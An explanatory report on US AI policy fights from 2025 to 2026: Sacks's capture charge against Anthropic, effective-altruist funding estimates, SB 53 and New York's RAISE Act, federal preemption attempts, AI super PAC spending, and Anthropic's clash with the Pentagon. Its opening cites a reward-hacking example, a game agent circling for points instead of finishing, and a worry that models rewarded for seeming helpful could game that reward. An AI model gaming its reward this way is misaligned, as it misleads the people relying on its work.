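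Clark based his concern partly on an example from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. They described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by being rewarded for points. It never finished the race, because it scored more by circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same high-scoring barrel and setting its boat on fire. Clark thought a language model that developers reward for seeming helpful could go wrong in the same way. He added that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of knowing it was an AI, and that AI tools were starting to write parts of their successors.

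Clark's policy requests were fairly modest. He wanted the public to make AI companies, including his own, publish data on jobs, mental health and badly behaved models. But he also wanted to tell far more people what the companies were worried about. He said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as an admission that fear is useful.

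Sacks wrote on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was applying Andreessen's theory of the bootleggers to a specific company, and he was still making the charge in August 2026. Fortune (2026) summarised the alleged strategy that month, explaining that Anthropic would use fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, and so get rid of start-ups and open-source models.

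Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, also defended the company, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

### Amodei's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer answer on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. He said the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming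 them would make no sense.

Much of the statement was about getting along with the administration. Amodei praised Vice President Vance's recent remarks on AI and mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He said Anthropic had opposed one proposal in Trump's budget bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He defended the company's hiring of several of Biden's AI officials by saying that every major AI company recruited from both parties. 404 Media thought he had written the statement to calm investors, which may well be true but doesn't change what SB 53 requires.

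The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, since a company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. Sacks would have had a better case about Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already published its safety protocols, so the law probably burdened it less than some of them. But those rivals don't seem to have minded much. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company was "pleased" with the law and that Meta called it a step in the right direction.

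Sacks gave little evidence that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. The company was certainly trying to influence policy, and spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. But Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 without Anthropic's support, and the company had got him to weaken it.

Sacks had his own financial interests in AI. In July 2025, his venture firm, Craft Ventures, funded Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron noted in its press release that the White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Sacks and Craft said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings.

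### What the billion dollars counts

Sacks based his claims about the donors on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She estimated that a few philanthropists had put more than $1 billion into work on "existential risk" from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Her estimate grew over time. *2023*, an article she published in Techdirt that December, put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. She added up public grant records from effective altruist organisations and two websites that track donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest included grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX's Future Fund, which collapsed with the exchange in 2022. A later summary put the total at $883 million.

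Neither total included the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The claim of "over $1 billion" depended on including FLI. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that adding FLI's $665 million would raise the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

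Nearly all of FLI's $665 million was one gift. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces it to Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave FLI a large quantity of the memecoin Shiba Inu. The paper corrects Weiss-Blatt's earlier article, which had said that nearly 90% of FLI's funds came from Elon Musk, who was the main funder only until 2021.

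The gift makes up more than half of the $1.1 billion and over two-fifths of the $1.5 billion. It is also larger than her entire first total, which is hard to reconcile with her description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. The amount FLI has spent on AI may also be very different from the amount it received.

Weiss-Blatt deliberately left out grants for work on more immediate problems such as jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. That makes sense for a study of existential risk, and it avoids inflating the total with the causes of people like Timnit Gebru. But she counted scientific research along with advocacy, so a grant to a university laboratory that studies how neural networks work is added to the same total as a grant to a group that lobbies Congress. Adding up several funds can also count a dollar twice if one fund gives to another, and her article does not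 explain how she dealt with this.

Her totals are still useful because they show that a handful of donors paid for much of the field. She drew them from records that the donors had mostly published. But they cannot show how much money went into persuading the public, which is the number Sacks needed for his argument.

### Sacks's argument, step by step

Sacks started from the view that "Doomer narratives were wrong," as he wrote in August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Five American companies were competing closely, so no single model had pulled far ahead. This was a fair point against people who had expected one developer to dominate by then, though Sacks acknowledged that the race "could change". It did not address whether a model might escape human control or help someone make a weapon.

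He next argued that the warnings came from a single network. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups and described them as a "top down" movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups, and their members disagree about basic matters, including whether to pause AI development. Their shared funding gives them a reason not to offend the same few donors, so those donors have influence, but it falls well short of central direction.

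The argument's crucial claim was that the money had shaped public opinion. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The comparison can't support that explanation, because two countries polled at one time differ in many ways besides their philanthropy, including economic growth, trust in government and how freely people answer surveys. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks said at Davos two months later that optimism about AI was "a lot lower" in Western countries generally. That undermines his explanation, because a mostly American lobbying network could not easily have caused lower optimism across the West.

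Weiss-Blatt blames the news business as well as the movement's donors in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Freethink essay drawn from a book in progress. Steve Rose, an editor at The Guardian, wrote in 2023 that its article on "AI worst case scenarios" had drawn five times as many readers as the one on the best cases. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed, pointed to the films about AI taking over the world that everyone has grown up with. Because frightening stories draw readers, newspapers would have printed many of them without any grants.

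Adelstein also objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors talk about extinction. He gave Roytburg no data, but if he is right, the donors' money has not made extinction the public's main worry. Sacks, however, treated warnings about jobs as part of the same influence operation, including one that Barack Obama shared earlier in the year. If those warnings count as evidence of a campaign about extinction, almost any worry about AI could.

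Finally, Sacks needed a motive, and he had better evidence for one. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic as well as leading donors to AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A donor who owns part of a company has a financial reason to want rules that favour it. These investments connect the donors to Anthropic more directly than Weiss-Blatt's totals do, but they leave open whether any such rules existed.

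Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Adelstein replied that some rich people agree that AI is dangerous, but that this "isn't an argument against it".

### The charge in friendly media

Sacks had made much of this argument earlier on *All-In*. On the spring episode attacking the AI diffusion rule, he and his co-hosts accused effective altruists of faking grassroots support. They said that Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and former Biden officials wanted a left-wing government to control AI, and they blamed the same group for the image generator that had drawn a black George Washington. Google built that generator, and the hosts did not show that effective altruists were involved.

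The hosts also accused Anthropic of wanting a pause. The famous call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, whose main early funder was Musk, and Anthropic was training new models as fast as it could. In the same conversation, the hosts agreed that AI might be an existential risk and praised Anthropic's product.

Conservative outlets supplied other parts of the case. The Washington Examiner's reporting on Horizon fellows in government offices at least described a real programme and printed its reply. An opinion column from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which lets other publishers use its articles for free, was much less careful. Erwin, who worked at the conservative lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, wrote in *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race* that the movement had gone from better charity to "be nice to China".

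Erwin argued that rules slow American companies down and so help Huawei. That is a reasonable prediction about effects, but the headline is about what effective altruists want, and the evidence suggests otherwise. Institutions with EA funding had spent years arguing for tighter chip controls on China, as Jacobin had complained. In his October statement, Amodei called selling American chips to China the real danger to American leadership in AI.

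Erwin also wrote that Senator Richard Blumenthal's plan to license AI developers was "the brainchild of an EA-funded fellow in his office". Blumenthal did have such a fellow, but Erwin offered no evidence that the fellow had thought of the plan. Blumenthal proposed it with Josh Hawley, a Republican.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had its own theory about who was behind its critics. While fighting a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure itself, it sought documents from groups that had criticised it. On the evening of August 19, 2025, a man brought legal papers to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had published a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its days as a little-known nonprofit.

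OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity with little connection to AI safety. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* describes a suspicion inside OpenAI that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were backing its opponents. Both men ran competing AI companies, so OpenAI was looking for commercial rivals behind the campaign, unlike Sacks, who was looking for philanthropists.

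The San Francisco Standard had already reported on the subpoenas when Nathan Calvin described his own in October. Calvin was by then a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that had helped draft SB 53. According to The Decoder, he said OpenAI had demanded his communications about the bill with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. He believed the company was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

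Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and had not been fully open about its funding, according to Fortune (2025). Johnston answered that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said "man I wish". Instead, the company had demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring.

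Kwon's reason explains some of OpenAI's requests. If a rival were secretly paying for a campaign against the company, a court might well want to know, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. It is much harder to see why a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure required Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill. But those messages would have been useful to a company that wanted to know how its opponents lobbied.

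## State AI laws, election money and the split among Republicans

SB 53, the bill that Nathan Calvin's subpoena centred on, became law in California in September 2025. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The White House and much of the AI industry wanted Congress to preempt such laws, but Congress declined twice in 2025 because many Republicans joined Democrats in opposing preemption.

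### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage). They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

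SB 53 leaves out the most disputed parts of SB 1047. It does not require a company to be able to shut a model down or to undergo an annual outside audit, and it does not forbid a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, while technology trade groups opposed it.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman from Manhattan and former computer engineer, sponsored it in the Assembly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53 and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York still gives companies only 72 hours to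 report a safety incident, and it is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee them from 2027. Leading the Future, a super PAC that investors in OpenAI helped to fund, opposed the original bill but accepted the modified one, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

Both laws focus on the largest companies. David Sacks objected mainly to the number of state laws, and at Davos in January 2026 he worried about "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, but most never became law. Complying with fifty different sets of rules would still be expensive, and would burden a small company more than Google.

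### The moratorium in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill by one vote. The ban would have covered nearly all state laws aimed at AI models or automated decisions, without setting federal rules to replace them.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority only if its provisions affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers, but she soon backed out, saying the exemptions were too weak. On July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove the pause, which the law firm Fisher Phillips calls already "watered down". The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal. Once his deal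 with Blackburn had collapsed, the pause was going to fail, and supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it.

Trump tried again in November, urging Congress to put a federal standard in the annual defence bill or pass one separately. Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the renewed effort, which Quinlan (2025) described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, warned that the provision might void many state laws protecting children. The left-leaning Center for American Progress had called Cruz's earlier moratorium dangerous and overreaching. On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting the provision in the defence bill because other Republicans did not want it there, according to Belanger (2025) in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

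Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the same mistake, offering no meaningful federal standard in exchange for the state laws. Transformer had funding from Coefficient Giving and was not neutral in the argument, but its explanation fits the record. Nathan Leamer, who ran Leading the Future's advocacy arm, said in TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* that he would support preemption without new consumer protections for AI. He thought existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough, and that courts could deal with harms after they happened. Legislators who were hearing from parents about chatbots found this position hard to accept.

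### The December order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he used the means he had:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to sue states, arguing for example that their AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose part of their share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
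- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when state laws that make a model alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.
- Sacks and Michael Kratsios would draft a preemption bill for Congress. It was not to touch state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or states' own use of AI.

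Most of these tools were legally uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mainly affected farmers in other states, which weakened the commerce argument. It was also unclear whether either commission had the authority to displace state rules for AI models. But the order could still discourage legislators, because a state can lose money or spend years in court even if it eventually wins. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

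Trump's stated reasons, which did not include effective altruism, were competition with China, the burden of fifty sets of rules and ideological bias in AI.

### The proposals of 2026

The White House then proposed a framework under which Congress would set national rules and the states could not write their own. Newsday reported in June that Washington had made little progress on it.

The most serious bipartisan attempt was the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which also contained the plan for licensed private auditors. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into law. The time limit was a concession, since states could resume regulating AI afterwards unless Congress acted again. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of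 state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not expect quick results. In August, the only enacted law on the law firm Steptoe's (2026) list of selected AI legislation was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. In December, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the newly elected Congress might agree on a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

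### Republicans who wanted rules

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the budget bill and learned about the moratorium afterwards. She said she would have voted no if she had read that section, because it violated states' rights and nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders in June 2025 to oppose the moratorium, also on grounds of federalism. Sanders later stressed protecting children. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah wanted to keep the AI laws his state had already passed. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. He said Florida should be free to deal with censorship, apps that prey on children, and the power and water that data centres use. Bove notes that DeSantis also called for limits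 on building data centres.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed the most far-reaching legislation. He introduced bills to keep AI companions away from minors and, with Democrat Mark Warner, to make companies report jobs lost to AI. He and Richard Blumenthal also proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Steve Bannon, who shared Hawley's distrust of the technology companies, warned that AI would wipe out the entry-level jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and he used his *War Room* podcast to rally listeners against preemption.

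Of these proposals, Hawley's testing bill came closest to what longtermists wanted. The others drew on concerns that conservatives had held for years before Congress discussed frontier models. State power, children's screen use and the "deplatforming" of conservatives all gave Republicans reasons to distrust Silicon Valley that had nothing to do with Dustin Moskovitz. Republican voters were also about as wary of AI as Democrats. A 2025 Pew poll cited in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it.

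The split sometimes put Republicans in conflict with the White House. Early in 2026, Trump's staff pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won his state Senate race that June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Humans First

Humans First, a campaign group that called for AI regulation, was the best evidence critics of effective altruism had of a donor network at work on the right. Joe Allen, a writer and editor for Bannon's *War Room*, was using the phrase "humans first" by May 2025. He thought the warnings of people he called "doomers" were exaggerated but could support a popular movement. That summer he began talks with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047. In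 January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the center gave it a start-up loan.

The group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Amy Kremer, who led the right, had organised some of the first Tea Party protests and helped obtain the permit for the rally before the January 6 riot. In April the group dropped its left wing, and Kremer became chair of an organisation for "grassroots conservatives". She told the Washington Examiner that left and right worked too differently to share a group (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In Transformer's view, conservative criticism of the group's ties to effective altruism also played a significant part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

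On May 18, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contrasted this with the prevailing view in the White House, which favored light regulation and overturning most state AI laws. The letter warned against letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the signers included an official of the Future of Life Institute.

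In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had built and disguised for conservatives. He pointed out that its founders worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that its early Instagram posts showed mostly staff of similar organisations. Sacks promoted a version of the article on X. Transformer reported that Schachtel also advised Innovation Council Action, a group on the other side of the AI debate.

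Kremer denied taking money from Moskovitz and said she didn't know him. She told the Washington Examiner that he had not funded the center in several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. Her answer was incomplete, as she later confirmed to Transformer that the group had not repaid the center's loan. She would not say how large the loan was. It is unclear who else funded the group.

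Schachtel was right about where the group came from, and its founders would have done better to say so at the start. His claim about censorship is much weaker, since the letter asked for safety tests, not controls on political speech. He also conceded that Bannon's scepticism about AI "might be fairly perceived as genuine", and wrote that the organisers had "harvested" such views without creating them. He was describing ordinary coalition-building with undisclosed money. People can fairly object to that, but it does not make the supporters fake. When Humans First co-hosted a protest against a data centre in New Jersey that summer, most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group beyond its name. Local residents had organised against the project themselves.

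The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, claimed in May that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years and had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as "cover". The total included grants to nonprofits and left-of-centre political causes. It is several times larger than Nirit Weiss-Blatt's highest estimate for work on AI's existential risk, so most of it was probably not spent on AI. Most interest groups hire Republican lobbyists when Republicans control Washington.

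Later critics attacked Humans First over its associates. In *Fake MAGA?*, published in The Daily Wire, Berrien reported that Humans First was organising its protests through a leftist network. Leamer compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation and one national standard, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also contributed. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more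 than $140 million. The group spent through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 opposing its industry's critics and supporting its allies in both parties. Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI. Before the March primary in Texas, its affiliate American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future also helped fund a PAC for Byron Donalds, a candidate to succeed DeSantis as governor of Florida, KERA News (2026) reported.

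Public First was founded to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran the network, which had a separate arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Dario Amodei separately gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

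Carson objected to the idea that Public First was Anthropic's tool. He told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, and he called the contest "two philosophical movements fighting it out". His reply addresses that charge but leaves Public First open to criticism over undisclosed donors, because a nonprofit of this kind need not name them. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* pointed out in May that the source of the money Public First's super PACs had spent was still undisclosed. The condition on Anthropic's gift also restricts the group less than it seems to, because receiving $20 million for public education lets it use more of its other money on elections.

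Leading the Future was not especially open either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, reports that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog said this broke disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran in 2026 for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. Leading the Future chose him as its first big target because of the RAISE Act and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total for Bores at $19 million, probably because that figure includes other groups. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million. Outside spending in the race passed $40 million, the most for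 any House primary of the year.

Bores's opponents thus brought the capture charge into a Democratic primary. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "dark-money groups" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy heir also running for the seat, told Bores he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores replied that the race had started with "AI megadonors" pledging $10 million to stop him. He was right about the order of events, since Public First was formed in response to Leading the Future, but by June his side was outspending Leading the Future's by about two to one.

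Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million to help Lasher, who was the favourite.

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, but it did little for the group's policies, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. Calvin, of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading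 the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in that account, and Public First's $15 million must also have helped Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted politicians who regulated AI without the industry to expect attacks, while Public First wanted them to expect help. Neither message came through very clearly, because the margin of defeat was four points and both leading candidates had backed the same law.

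### The November midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, mostly in the primaries. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

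A high win rate therefore says little about these groups' influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that small sums for near-certain winners earn goodwill and improve a PAC's record. The closer contests tell more. The figures here come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
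| South Carolina, Senate | About $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre super PAC | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
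| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

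White puts the South Carolina figure at nearly $4.1 million. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though two of the three Republicans it supported in these races also lost. Both networks did badly mainly because they backed Republicans in a Democratic year. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

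Voters seem to have cared much more about data centres than about frontier models. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" in advertisements about the cost of living, and voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning had pro-AI records. This finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because Newsweek did not compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, and congressional Republicans tend to favour building data centres.

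In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Donors worried about extinction may have encouraged some of that opposition, for example through the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First. But people who live near proposed data centres have their own complaints about power, water and noise, which differ from the concerns that effective altruists spent a decade funding work on.

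## The conflict with Anthropic and the turn to pre-release review, January to August 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action and fell out with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism and cut the company off. By summer, other administration officials were deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a power that Biden's AI order had not given anyone.

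### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon later adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model, so it had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

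In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering similar language for every AI contract and promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

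Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough.

The Pentagon answered that the military should decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, he had good reason to object, since a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have solved that problem.

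At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Biden had used the same act to make AI companies file reports, and conservatives had called that overreach.

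### "Defective altruism"

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and wrote that its "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

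In October 2025, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using the government to hurt its competitors. Hegseth instead accused it of refusing the government something, and that refusal put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. Effective altruism explains little about the two limits. People who have never heard of longtermism also worry about government surveillance, and Amodei's argument about weapons concerned the reliability of a current product.

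Anthropic's supporters in court came from well outside the movement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had made the fullest accusation of capture against the sponsors of SB 1047, also joined a brief.

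The Center for AI Safety, which has EA funding, had supposedly helped Anthropic to capture Washington. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* did say that the Pentagon had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work. But the same issue criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and said that competition was making the leading companies weaken their safety commitments.

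### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The courts have reached opposite conclusions.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing |
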